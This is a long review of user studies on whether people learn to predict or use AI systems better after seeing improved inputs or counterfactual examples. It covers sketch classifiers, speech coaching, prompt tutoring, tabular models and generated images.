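Schneider recruited 200 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person copied five sketches in two versions, the original and one optimised for recognition, in random order. Both versions had numbers and arrows. The classifier recognised 54% of the copies of originals and 68% of the copies of optimised sketches (p below 0.02).

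The comparison is fair in that people copied both versions under the same conditions. But the gain is larger than it would be in ordinary use, because Schneider chose half of the originals from sketches the classifier had misread. The classifier already recognised about 90% of ordinary sketches, so even perfect coaching could add only about 10 percentage points.

Copying also lost much of the improvement. Across the full test set, optimisation cut errors from 10.3% to 2.0%, correcting about four in five of the misread sketches. If the misread sketches in the experiment were typical, perfect copies would have scored about 50% for the originals and 90% for the optimised versions. The actual gap was 14 points, roughly a third of the expected 40. The random shifts had suggested that these sketches could tolerate imprecise drawing, but people evidently make other kinds of errors, perhaps changing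 the proportions of a whole figure. The results also exclude copies that had the wrong number of strokes or took more than a minute, so the people who struggled most aren't counted as failures.

Copying an original sketch took 23.2 seconds on average, and copying an optimised version took 1.7 seconds less. The p-value was 0.21, so a difference at least this large would occur about one time in five even if the optimised sketches saved no time. Schneider nevertheless concludes that the experiment confirmed that they save time. Schneider (2022), a journal article on the same approach, also reports that mimicking the proposals takes less effort. Optimised sketches may really save time, especially those optimised for effort, but the people in this experiment copied only sketches optimised for recognition.

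The experiment shows that people can reproduce an improved input well enough to improve the classifier's results. This was worth checking, because the changes could have been too subtle or too awkward to draw by hand. But it isn't evidence of learning. Participants copied other people's sketches while looking at them, so they did not have to overcome their own habits or remember anything. They never drew an angel from memory afterwards, or tried a new object to which the same lesson might apply. Nor did anyone ask them which sketches the classifier would misread, so the experiment did not measure whether they understood the classifier.

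A test of learning would start by having people draw objects. One group would then see improved versions of their own drawings, another would see a single well-recognised example of each object, and a third would only practise. Some time later, everyone would draw those objects again without help, along with objects they had not practised. Schneider argues for personal proposals on the grounds that small changes are easier to learn and preserve people's individual styles. That is plausible, but showing everyone the same clear example would be much simpler, so the test would need to compare the two.

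### Coaching speakers in the 1980s

An older experiment followed people's own input over several weeks, though it coached them with advice instead of changed examples. In *Goats to Sheep* (1989), Danis studied 12 people learning to use Tangora, an experimental IBM dictation system with a 20,000-word vocabulary. They read sentences aloud, saw which words the system got wrong, and tried to adjust. Each week, Danis also suggested changes to how they spoke, such as slowing down or pronouncing the first sound of each word more clearly.

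The average error rate fell from 8.4% in the first week to 5.6% in the fourth, but Tangora also built a new model of each person's voice every week. Error rates did not improve between one new voice model and the next. In the third week, speakers had an error rate of 6.9% with the latest voice model and 10.3% with the one from the first week, which was worse than the 8.4% they had started with. Danis could not separate the effect of practice from the effect of retraining, but found no sign that practice made people clearer to a machine that stayed the same.

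Advice could also backfire. One man had trouble pausing between words. When he tried to fix this, he began to stress the last sound of each word, and the system turned "heart" into "hearts" and "detail" into "detailed". An improved recording might have made the intended change clearer to him, but he could have exaggerated that change too.

Speech recognisers now also change without their users' involvement. *Voice-Assisted Technology for People With Parkinson's Disease Experiencing Speech and Voice Difficulties* warns that updates can come without notice, making it hard to measure a patient's progress. It also says that users often can't tell whether their speech or the device caused an error, and that practising with misleading responses may reinforce bad speech habits. There is little evidence on such practice. *Voice-Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice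 Concerns*, a review of voice assistants for people with speech difficulties, found only five studies that met its criteria, and only one was even a partly randomised trial.

### Improved speech and prompts

A machine can also misinterpret a prompt, the written request a person gives to a language model or image generator. Generative models can now rewrite a prompt, or re-record a sentence in the speaker's own voice, far more easily than Schneider's systems could redraw a digit. But there appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers showed people improved versions of their own prompts or speech and then tested what they produced without help.

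The speech systems come closest in form. In *AI Twin*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a system for people learning English. A learner who said "I want one hot latte... medium size" heard "Can I have a medium hot latte?" in a clone of their own voice. Twenty Korean adults tried this, the same rephrasing in a neutral voice, and written corrections. On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, the cloned voice averaged 4.83, the neutral voice 4.77 and the corrections 4.03. Rephrasing engaged the learners more than correction did, but the scores showed no clear advantage for the cloned voice over the neutral one.

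Park and colleagues did not try to measure learning. Nine learners thought the corrections taught them more, and nine thought the cloned voice did. The design also removed a natural source of feedback, because the AI conversation partner responded to the improved sentence and learners never found out whether it would have understood the original.

Valdivia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Pronunciation Deviation Analysis Through Voice Cloning and Acoustic Comparison*, also generate a corrected version of a person's speech in their own voice. They compare the two recordings moment by moment and treat the largest differences as likely mispronunciations. They tested whether the comparison locates errors, but not whether speakers then stop making them. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (2026) describes several similar systems.

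Prompting tools usually improve a person's request while they are using the system. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) presents a tool that asks users questions in the form of images, estimates what they want, and writes an optimised prompt. In a study, 128 people rated the resulting images as matching their intentions 19.8% better. The tool therefore helps, but people might go back to their old prompts without it.

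MIT Sloan describes an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 1,900 people to one of three versions of the image generator DALL-E. In one version, a language model rewrote users' prompts without their knowledge, so they had no chance to learn from the rewriting. Participants got better at prompting without any instruction, and their changes to their prompts accounted for nearly half of the improvement that came with the newer model. So experiments on coaching, like those on explanations, need a comparison group that gets the same practice.

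### Prompting after the help has gone

Several experiments tested people's unaided prompts after other kinds of teaching. In *Structured Prompts, Better Outcomes?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2025) studied 58 students in a graduate robotics course. For two lab sessions, 26 students had to write their ChatGPT requests through a form that asked for the purpose and details of each request, while the other 32 used ChatGPT freely. Students using the form more often wrote clear prompts aimed at understanding the code, and students who wrote such prompts tended to learn more. In the third session everyone used ChatGPT freely, and the better habits did not carry over. Most students had not seen the point of the form.

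In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 people wrote two workplace briefs with AI. For the first brief, a randomly chosen group had on-screen controls, generated to fit the task, that prompted them to specify their goals and divide the work into parts. Nobody had the controls for the second brief, but that group still wrote better briefs, and in their prompts they stated their goals more clearly and broke the task down better.

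The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kewenig and colleagues had five times as many participants, so they could detect smaller effects. Their participants also wrote the second brief in the same session and may have just continued what they had been doing minutes earlier, whereas Brender and colleagues tested students in a separate lab session. Controls that adapt to the task may also teach more than a fixed form. The positive result comes from a randomised experiment, though its plan wasn't registered in advance. It makes short-term learning credible but doesn't show that the habit lasts.

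Smaller studies report improvement after direct feedback or lessons. In *Improving Student-AI Interaction Through Pedagogical Prompting* (2025), 22 students took a lesson on asking AI for help with programming, and their prompts improved on all six things it taught, such as stating their own level and describing where they were stuck. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning* (2025), pupils received feedback on their prompts during a school module, and more of them included the necessary background in the third task than in the first (p = 0.039). Neither result separates the effect of the teaching from the effect of practice.

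The same problem affects *Prompt Coach* (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 professional software developers. The developers wrote prompts for three programming tasks, spent an hour with an AI tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it. Their average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100. They improved most at stating constraints and at specifying what the program should do when something goes wrong. Their scores for clarity, already the highest at the start, did not change. A language model graded the prompts using the same criteria and set-up as the tutor, so the developers may partly have learned to write prompts that this grader scores highly. Mehra and colleagues did not check whether the new prompts led to better code.

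Their tutor asks developers questions instead of showing them an improved prompt. It generates code from the developer's prompt, keeps the code hidden, and uses it to find what the prompt leaves out. It then asks about the gap, such as what the function should do if the input list is empty. Mehra and colleagues argue that developers learn more by working out the correction themselves. If they are right, a finished example may fix one prompt well but be a poor way to teach someone to write the next one, though they did not compare the two approaches.

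## Do people predict a model better after seeing changed examples?

Counterfactual examples sometimes help people predict a model's output on new cases, but in controlled experiments the gains have been small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The gains are much larger when people can reuse the examples they have just seen. Most of these experiments used tables of data and very simple models.

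### Drink-driving decisions

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the counterfactual group scored 4.6 percentage points higher than the control group, or three to four more right answers out of 80. The paper gives the effect size as 0.22 standard deviations, but its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.57, a medium effect by the usual convention.

The lead did not change significantly in the second half of the experiment, when nobody saw explanations, so participants must have remembered something about the app.

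In the second half, participants in all groups did better on gender and stomach fullness, which have two possible values each, than on body weight and drinking time, which had 36 and 60 different values in the study's cases. People tended to do worse on features with more values, and Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of values matters.

The choice of questions may also partly explain the better scores on categorical features. Each question focused on one feature, and changing that feature alone had to reverse the app's output. After the same drinks, a man has a lower blood alcohol level than a woman of the same weight, so a man could appear in a gender question only if he was under the limit, and a woman only if she was over it. Anyone who noticed this could answer every gender question correctly without looking at anything else. The same shortcut works for full and empty stomachs,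 but not for weight, because someone who weighs 75 kg could be on either side of the limit. It would also fail on drinkers who weren't selected this way.

### Insulin advice

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) reports the diabetes study mentioned earlier. The researchers asked 45 people to imagine that they had diabetes and were using a system that advised them to take more or less insulin than usual. Participants saw the system's advice for 18 situations, each described by three factors, such as hours of sleep and planned exercise.

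One group also read rules about when the advice would change, such as a temperature above which the system would have advised a different dose. These rules, which the researchers wrote by hand, are closer to region counterfactuals than to single examples. Another group saw two similar past cases, one for each kind of advice, and a control group saw no explanations. Everyone then predicted the advice for 30 new situations and named the factor that determined it.

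The rules greatly helped people name the decisive factor, and the type of explanation accounted for 41% of the variation in those scores. The groups did not differ significantly in predicting the advice (p = 0.264). The effect size printed for the prediction test is a copy of the one for naming the factor, but the p-value implies that explanations accounted for only about 6% of the variation in prediction scores. The past cases did not significantly improve either score.

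Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that the situations were too intuitive. Even the control group named the decisive factor nearly 70% of the time, when guessing would have given 33%. Participants who saw explanations also said they had trouble applying them to new situations.

The experiment had only 15 people in each group. If the true improvement in prediction were 0.57 standard deviations, as in the drink-driving experiment, a comparison between two groups of this size would miss it about two times in three, so the two results are compatible.

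### The same questions before and after

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The methods explained two classifiers, one that labelled film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

In one kind of test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the test. In the other kind, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the edited version, first without explanations and then with them. The model got half of the test cases wrong, so students could not do well just by giving the correct answers.

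The counterfactual method showed students a series of edits that turned an input into one with the other label, along with the model's score at each step. After seeing these explanations, students predicted the review classifier 1.9 points less accurately and the income classifier 5.3 points more accurately. Neither change was significant. The 95% confidence intervals were about −15 to +11 points for reviews and −5 to +15 for income, so the method may have helped more than it did in the drink-driving experiment, or not at all.

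One film review shows why text is difficult. The classifier had labelled "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Students had to predict its label for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid". The counterfactual explanation showed them a different edit, which the classifier labelled negative: "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events." Hase and Bansal comment that it is hard to tell whether this sentence resembles the test sentence in any way that affects the classifier's label. The classifier labelled the test sentence negative, and only 7 of 13 responses across all the methods were right.

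Two other methods produced significant gains. LIME, which estimates feature importance near a particular input, raised accuracy on the income data by about 11 points. A method that compared each input with a typical training case raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points. But Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons of this kind, and about one in 20 would be significant by chance even if no method worked. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice may also account for part of the gains.

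### Feeding aliens

*Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl et al., 2023) found much larger effects with an online game. In each of 12 rounds, players chose how many leaves from each of five plants to feed a pack of aliens, and a model predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. After every two rounds, players saw a summary of those choices and their results. About half also saw a counterfactual for each choice, a combination of leaves that would have worked better.

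The first experiment had 39 players, and growth depended on three of the plants. Players without counterfactuals learned nothing useful, and all ended with two aliens, the minimum. From the ninth choice onwards, players with counterfactuals were ahead by at least 1.7 standard deviations. In a second experiment with 43 new players, growth depended on only two plants. Some players without counterfactuals now improved, but from the fifth choice onwards, those with counterfactuals were still ahead by at least 1.5 standard deviations.

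The game rewarded players for finding inputs with a good output, not for predicting the model's output for a given input. Each counterfactual was an input with a good output, or at least a step towards one, so players could copy it in the next round and do well without knowing why it worked.

After the game, Kuhl and colleagues asked players which plants had mattered. In the first experiment, players with counterfactuals gave 3.0 correct answers on average and the others gave 1.9. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, not a significant difference. This measure may be too crude, because all the players with counterfactuals identified the plant that drove growth most directly, compared with 57% of the others. Even so, the two groups differed much less consistently in knowledge than in performance.

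### Judging a model's confidence

Le, Miller and colleagues (2023) tested whether changed examples help people understand a model's reported confidence in its output, in *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals*. Their examples change the model's confidence but not its predicted category, so they are not counterfactual examples in the strict sense. In one case, the model was 57.8% confident that a service worker earned less than $50,000, but 30.1% confident for a manager with otherwise identical details.

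They ran the experiment with 90 people on income data and another 90 on data about employees leaving a company. In each group of 90, 30 people saw changed examples in a table, 30 saw a graph of how confidence varied with one feature, and 30 saw no explanations. Participants answered ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident about. Both kinds of explanation improved scores on both datasets. The effect size r was above 0.41, where 0.3 counts as medium and 0.5 as large.

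The control group saw three people with the same predicted category and no confidence values, so it had almost no information to help it answer the questions. The other groups could sometimes nearly read the answer from what they were shown. For instance, a table could show the model's confidence for a service worker, a skilled specialist and a manager, and a question could then ask about three people who differed only in having those occupations.

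Participants' written reasons show that many looked for the most similar example instead of a general pattern. In one question, the options were daily pay rates of 200, 201 and 247. The model was more confident that an employee would leave if their pay was lower, so the right answer was 200. One participant chose 247 because it was closest to 400, the rate with the highest confidence in the example. Others refused to apply an example about a sales representative to a lab technician, even though pay affected confidence in the same direction for both.

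### Results from 2025 and 2026

The most relevant recent experiment is by Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices with the help of a model. Four groups first saw the model's predictions with point counterfactuals, region counterfactuals, feature importance scores or no explanation. They then tried to predict the model's output for new houses without help, and the groups did not differ significantly in how well they did this. Region counterfactuals did help people estimate the true price while the prediction and explanation were on screen.

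This experiment was larger than the earlier ones, with about 59 people per group, so its null result is stronger evidence. But predicting a price is harder than choosing between two categories, and the houses had ten features, so a few examples may not have been enough to learn from.

Other recent studies of counterfactuals asked people for opinions instead of testing their predictions. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), 167 people rated counterfactuals on scales such as satisfaction. In *From Facts to Foils* (2025), 17 people chose between causal and counterfactual explanations of how a smart home behaved. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests predictions before and after explanations, but those are explanations that language models write about their own answers, which a later section covers. Its test subjects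 include both people and language models. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models standing in for people can bypass the explanations, so their scores cannot replace tests with people.

The table compares people who saw changed examples or contrastive rules with people who saw no explanation. The before-and-after experiment instead compares people's scores with their own earlier scores. SD stands for standard deviations.

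| Study | People | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues | 127 | Predicting the app's output | Better by 4.6 points, about 0.57 SD |
| Van der Waa and colleagues | 45 | Naming the decisive factor | Much better with rules; 41% of variation |
| | | Predicting the advice | No significant difference |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 | Predicting labels of film reviews | −1.9 points, not significant |
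| | | Predicting income categories | +5.3 points, not significant |
| Kuhl and colleagues | 39 and 43 | Finding inputs with a good output | Better by at least 1.5 SD late in the game |
| | | Naming the plants that mattered | Better only in the harder game |
| Le and colleagues | 90 and 90 | Judging where confidence is highest | Better, r above 0.41 |
| Röber and colleagues | 236 | Predicting the model's price | No significant difference |

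### Why the results differ

One reason is that the tests require people to do different things. The insulin rules, for example, stated the decisive factor, but people had to take a further step to predict the advice in a new situation.

Different tests can give different results even when people have seen the same explanations, so researchers who each use only one test could easily reach different conclusions. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) used three tests of whether people understood a system that recommends things to groups. People predicted its output, spotted errors, and answered questions about how changes would affect the recommendation. The questions about changes were the hardest. Without explanations, they took an average of 113 seconds each, compared with 52 for predictions and 37 for spotting errors, because people had to work out several outputs in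 a row.

The groups also saw different amounts of information about the model. People who read "John would have been under the limit with 3 units instead of 5" learn the app's output for a second case. In the first half of the drink-driving experiment, the counterfactual group therefore learned the output for 80 cases and the control group for 40. In the alien game, players with counterfactuals saw up to ten extra combinations, all better than the ones they had tried, before their last two choices. In the confidence experiment, the control group never saw the quantity it had to judge.

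This makes it hard to say whether the counterfactual form helped or whether people just benefited from more data. An experiment could settle this by showing the control group the same extra cases as separate people, without pointing out what had changed. None of these experiments did so. The distinction may not matter much to someone who only wants to explain a model, since every counterfactual supplies an extra case, but it matters a great deal for the claim that counterfactuals work because they match the way people think.

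Prior knowledge can also limit how much explanations help. The drink-driving app and the insulin system both followed rules that the researchers treated as correct, so someone who already knew about alcohol or insulin could score well without learning anything about the system. The gains were largest in the alien-feeding task, where nobody had prior knowledge.

But people who know nothing about a subject may also struggle to use an explanation. Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, ran randomised experiments with four types of explanation, including counterfactuals. Participants predicted either whether a defendant would reoffend within two years or what kind of trees covered a piece of land. The experiments tested whether explanations improved people's understanding of the model, helped them notice when it was uncertain, and led them to trust it to the right degree. The results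 differed greatly between the tasks. On the tree task, which people knew little about, many of the explanation types met none of the three criteria. The alien game may have avoided this problem because players could use the examples without interpreting them.

Features with few values are easier to learn because one example covers more of the possibilities. An example comparing a full stomach with an empty one covers both values, but one comparing 75 kg with 90 kg doesn't directly show what happens at 60 kg. The way categories are written also matters. When Le and colleagues used numbers for categories such as job level, people often assumed that confidence rose steadily with the number. Among people who saw the examples in a table, this assumption accounted for 39 of the 41 classified errors on such features. Graphs reduced the number of these errors to 21, and none occurred on the income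 data, where categories had names.

### How the same experiment gets cited on both sides

Röber and colleagues list the drink-driving experiment among studies in which counterfactuals improved objective understanding, and shortly afterwards among studies that failed to confirm such an improvement. Both descriptions have some basis, because counterfactuals improved accuracy compared with no explanation, but not significantly compared with plain causal statements. Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) overstate the result in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* by reporting an improvement over both.

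Kuhl and colleagues first cite the insulin study as encouraging evidence, because people identified the relevant factors better and felt they understood the system. Later they cite it as a study that found no benefit for task performance. Both statements are correct, but they describe different measures. The second also draws on a separate experiment with 45 other people, in which explanations did not significantly increase the number of correct decisions.

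A 2009 experiment by Lim and colleagues shows the same pattern. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) reports that all the types of explanation in the experiment improved performance. Kuhl and colleagues report that "what if" explanations gave people no advantage in exploring an abstract system, and that only "why" explanations helped consistently across several measures. The summary "counterfactuals improved understanding" is therefore useful only if it also names the test and the comparison group.

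### Feeling informed

How well people say they understand a model is a poor guide to how well they can predict it. Across all participants in the insulin study, self-reported understanding had almost no correlation (−0.007) with success at predicting the advice. It did not correlate significantly with naming the decisive factor either.

Hase and Bansal asked students to rate whether each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". An explanation that combined several methods, including counterfactuals, received some of the highest ratings but did not significantly improve predictions. They also checked whether students predicted edited inputs more accurately after rating an explanation higher. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. They could not rule out a weak relationship, but it would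 be too weak to justify using ratings instead of testing students' predictions.

Counterfactuals don't always make people feel better informed. In the drink-driving experiment, people found them more satisfying than causal statements, by 0.76 standard deviations, and trusted them more, by 0.88. But neither rating was significantly higher than in the control group, which saw only a description of the outcome. The gap between counterfactuals and causal statements arose partly because people disliked the causal statements. Kuhl and colleagues also cite an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which counterfactuals improved neither performance nor ratings of helpfulness.

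Asking people whether an explanation would help others works no better. In the harder alien game, players without counterfactuals failed completely and rated the usability of their feedback at 1.2 out of 5, but they rated its usefulness to other people at 3.6. Players with counterfactuals learned much more, but rated their feedback at 3.4 on the same question.

### How many methods researchers have tested on people

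Published estimates of how many papers on counterfactuals include tests with people range from 7% to about a third. Most of them go back to the same survey by Keane and colleagues, which covered 117 papers and 100 distinct methods. It contains three different counts:

- 36 of the 117 papers, or 31%, reported any kind of user study.
- 25 papers, or 21% of the 117, tested a specific counterfactual method on people.
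- 7 of the 100 papers that proposed a method compared it with another method in a user study.

Later papers often misdescribe a number. Warren and colleagues give 21% as the share of papers with any user testing, but the correct figure is 31%. Kuhl and colleagues' "one in three" is a fair rounding of the 31%. Delaney and colleagues write in their summary that people have tested only about 7% of methods, but later explain that this figure refers to comparisons between methods. Röber and colleagues then cite Delaney and colleagues for the claim that only 7% of method papers include any type of user evaluation. Keane and colleagues counted some test with people for 25% of the methods.

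Surveys of explainable AI as a whole vary even more. Van der Waa and colleagues cite one in which only 5% of 381 papers focused explicitly on evaluation, and another in which 59% of 62 papers included an evaluation of their explanations with users. The figures do not conflict, because the first survey counted papers that were mainly about evaluation and the second counted any paper that included a user evaluation.

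Keane and colleagues found that most of the user studies they surveyed reported some benefit over no explanation, but many had few participants, unsuitable statistics or designs that others could not reproduce. Their survey dates from early 2021, when the share of papers with user studies was falling because researchers were publishing new methods faster than they were testing them.

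## Do generated images show people what a classifier relies on?

Generated images can help people see which features a classifier uses. But in the most careful experiment so far, they worked no better overall than ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score.

Images are harder to learn from than tables. An applicant who reads that a debt of 20 would have been low enough for approval knows which feature changed. Someone looking at an altered picture has to spot the change, put it into words and decide whether it matters. Experimenters also struggle to mark participants' answers, because they seldom know which features an image classifier has learned to use.

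### Two invented animals

In *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, and deciding how they would differ. Each animal consists of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. A Peeky has one pair of legs tucked in towards its body, while a Stretchy has the same pair stretched outwards.

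A few animals have these legs almost level with the end of the spine and are equally likely to be either kind. Among these, Sixt and colleagues made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so a classifier could gain accuracy by using colour. They also gave clear-cut Peekies squarer blocks and clear-cut Stretchies rounder ones, but block shape adds no information beyond the position of the legs. Background colour and posture varied at random.

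A classifier trained on biased images may still ignore the bias, so the researchers tested this one by changing one feature at a time and re-running it. Changing the leg position reversed its output for 41.7% of images, colour for 7.1%, block shape for 3.9% and background for 2.6%. Changes to leg position and colour moved the score in a consistent direction, as did changes to shape, though more weakly. Background changes moved it either way.

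The participants, who all had a university degree, watched tutorial videos about the animals and about machine learning. Each then saw 50 images and judged whether each of five features was relevant to the system. One group saw ordinary images in five columns, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. A second group saw counterfactual images in the same layout, with each row showing one animal altered to produce five different scores. An invertible neural network generated these images. A third group saw concept explanations, which highlight the regions of an image that match a pattern inside the network.

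Sixt and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses, main tests and rules for excluding people before collecting data. They expected people to do better with counterfactual images than with the sorted images, and worse with concepts. They had also checked that the sorted images left room for improvement. In an earlier study using those images, only 49% of people recognised that colour mattered.

Of the 240 people who completed the main experiment, the researchers analysed 192. The table shows how many judged each feature correctly.

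| Feature | Relevant? | Counterfactual images | Sorted images | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 85.9% | 45.8% |
| Colour | Yes | 82.3% | 59.2% | 32.2% |
| Block shape | Yes | 90.3% | 93.0% | 32.2% |
| Background | No | 79.0% | 95.8% | 18.6% |
| Posture | No | 71.0% | 70.4% | 32.2% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The overall difference between counterfactual and sorted images was not significant (p = 0.441). The differences for leg position, colour and background were significant after Sixt and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, but they had not preregistered those comparisons.

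The generated images make the colour bias easier to see. Some participants in every group expected all the images to fit a rule, and one cited the blue Stretchies as evidence that colour was irrelevant. Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. In a row of counterfactual images, the same animal changes colour as the score moves from Peeky to Stretchy, so people don't have to find a tendency among many exceptions.

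The concept group did worse than guessing. Calling every feature relevant would have scored 60%. Many people expected the display to highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently, but the highlighted regions often covered the whole animal, which doesn't show whether its colour or shape mattered.

The exclusions may make the counterfactual images look slightly more effective than they were. The researchers removed 48 people who had copied and pasted their written answers or seriously misunderstood the instructions, including 18 of the 80 people in the counterfactual group and 9 of the 80 who saw sorted images. If the generated images confused some of those 18, the comparison leaves out people for whom the method failed.

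### Faint changes in the background

The counterfactual group did worse on the background because the background changed slightly in the generated images. Sixt and colleagues trained a separate network to measure each feature and ran it on those images. On a scale from 0 to 1, leg position changed by 0.66 across an average row of images, colour by 0.44 and the background by 0.045.

In their written answers, 29 people said the background was irrelevant because they saw no change in it. Another 21 noticed a change. Nine of them decided it was too slight to count, and the other twelve wrongly concluded that the background mattered, after noticing a change that many people who answered correctly had missed.

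Their answer is also more defensible than the marking suggests. Changing only the background moved the classifier's score by a median of 0.52, compared with 0.58 for block shape, and reversed its output about one time in 38. Sixt and colleagues counted shape as relevant and background as irrelevant because only shape moved the score in a consistent direction. This definition is sensible, but participants had to choose between "relevant" and "irrelevant" and could not say that a feature mattered slightly or erratically.

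A display could state how much each feature changed, or the generator could keep the background fixed. Keeping it fixed would stop people from wrongly concluding in this case that the classifier relies on the background, but it would also hide that reliance when it is real.

### Chest X-rays and a weaker comparison

Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022) reported much clearer gains in *GANterfactual*. They trained a classifier to distinguish X-rays of healthy lungs from those of lungs with pneumonia, which appears as cloudy patches. They then used a GAN to produce counterfactual versions of the X-rays.

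The analysis covered 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in healthcare. Each saw 12 X-rays with a slider. For one group, the slider gradually turned the original into its counterfactual. For the other two groups, it faded in a heatmap of the regions that mattered most. One group's heatmaps were made with LIME and the other's with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces a network's output back to the parts of the image that contributed to it. Participants predicted the classifier's output for each X-ray and then learned the actual output.

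People shown counterfactual images predicted the classifier's output far better than the LRP and LIME groups, by 1.47 and 1.55 standard deviations respectively. But they could still see the explanation while they answered, and could probably infer the output from it. A counterfactual image has to lead to the other output, so if the slider made the lungs clearer, the classifier had presumably output "pneumonia", and if it made them cloudier, "healthy". A participant could do this without knowing what the classifier would do with a new X-ray.

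The heatmaps contained no such clue. Lungs are clear or cloudy in the same places, so a heatmap highlights much the same area for either output. Mertes and colleagues make this point, and recommend their method for classifiers that respond to texture. They don't claim it would work as well where an object's position matters.

In their other, more informative test, participants described what the classifier relied on after seeing the 12 cases, and two people marked whether the answers mentioned cloudiness or clarity. The counterfactual group outscored the LRP group by 0.85 standard deviations and the LIME group by 0.66. People who had seen heatmaps sometimes mentioned the abdomen, spine or armpits instead. Answers were marked on the assumption that the classifier used cloudiness, because cloudiness defined the category in its training data. If the classifier had also learned to use a mark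 left by an X-ray machine, a participant who spotted this would have received no credit for it.

Much of the apparent disagreement between the two experiments comes from their different comparison groups. Both found that counterfactual images worked better than highlighted regions. Sixt and colleagues found a gap of 52 percentage points, which would have looked like a huge success if they had not also tested sorted images. Mertes and colleagues had no group that saw only the X-rays and the classifier's outputs, so nobody knows how much larger their gain was than what such a group would have achieved.

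More recent researchers have also compared their methods with other explanation methods. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2025) compared its edited images with Grad-CAM, another heatmap method, and StylEx, an earlier method that edits images to explain a classifier.

### Teaching people to tell two kinds apart

Altered images can also teach people about what they show. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) used a bird classifier this way in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*. Their method takes photographs of two species and searches for the region of the second photograph that would most change the classifier's output if it replaced a region of the first. With a crested auklet and a red-faced cormorant, for example, it picks out the beaks.

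In the teaching experiment, 26 graduate students learned to distinguish pairs of bird species using nine training photographs and then classified five new ones from memory. After a wrong answer in training, one group saw the two decisive regions, another saw a Grad-CAM heatmap and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. On the test, the group shown the regions classified 78.8% of the birds correctly, compared with 74.3% for the heatmap group and 71.1% for the group given no explanation. The regions group's lead was significant only at the 87% confidence level over the group given no explanation, and only at the 51% level over the heatmap group. Differences of this size would often arise by chance. In a small follow-up, nine people with no knowledge of machine learning scored 72.4% with the explanations and 61.7% without them.

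The regions were also imperfect for teaching, because they fell on the same body part in both birds only 20% of the time. In one case, the method replaced a bird's head with another bird's legs. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) developed a method that pairs matching body parts, and found in a similar experiment that people learned better from these consistent pairs. *SCOUT* (2020) made the task harder by choosing two warblers that people cannot tell apart by colour alone. It also stopped learners from using cues outside the highlighted regions. Its results also suggested that such explanations can help beginners.

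Diffusion models can show the difference more directly, by gradually turning an image of one kind into an image of the other. In *Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion*, Chiquier, Avrech and colleagues (2025) made videos of this change for monarch and viceroy butterflies, which look very similar, and for two types of simulated black hole. The monarch gains the black line that crosses a viceroy's wing, and one type of black hole loses some of its bright ring while its wisps become more even. Astronomers had no established description of how the two types differ.

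Three groups of ten people studied their material for three minutes and then classified 50 images. For butterflies, people who had seen ordinary unpaired images scored 61.6% and people who had seen the new videos scored 87.8%. For black holes, the scores were 78.6% and 90.8%. Both gains were significant. The third group watched videos made with the best competing method and scored 62.8% on butterflies and 77.2% on black holes, about the same as people who had seen ordinary images. So a video helps only if it shows the right changes. With ten people per group, the size of the benefit is uncertain, but nine of the ten who watched the new butterfly videos scored above 80%.

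This is much stronger evidence than the bird experiments, although nobody tested how long the knowledge lasted. *L-WISE* (2024) also found that altered images can help people learn categories. Its method starts learners on easier images, enhances those images with a neural network, and reduces the enhancement as training goes on. Learners became more accurate on unaltered images and finished training sooner.

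### Learning the categories and learning the model

A person can become good at recognising butterflies without learning anything about a butterfly classifier. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two species with 90% accuracy. Someone who can identify both species perfectly, and who assumes the classifier is always right, will correctly predict 90% of its outputs but none of its errors.

Mertes and colleagues chose X-rays that would show whether people were predicting the classifier's answer or just the correct diagnosis. The classifier had misread six of the 12, so a radiologist who predicted the correct diagnosis every time would have scored 50%. Sixt and colleagues instead used a tutorial to teach everyone that the classifier relied on the animals' legs, and the harder part of the test was to find out what else it used.

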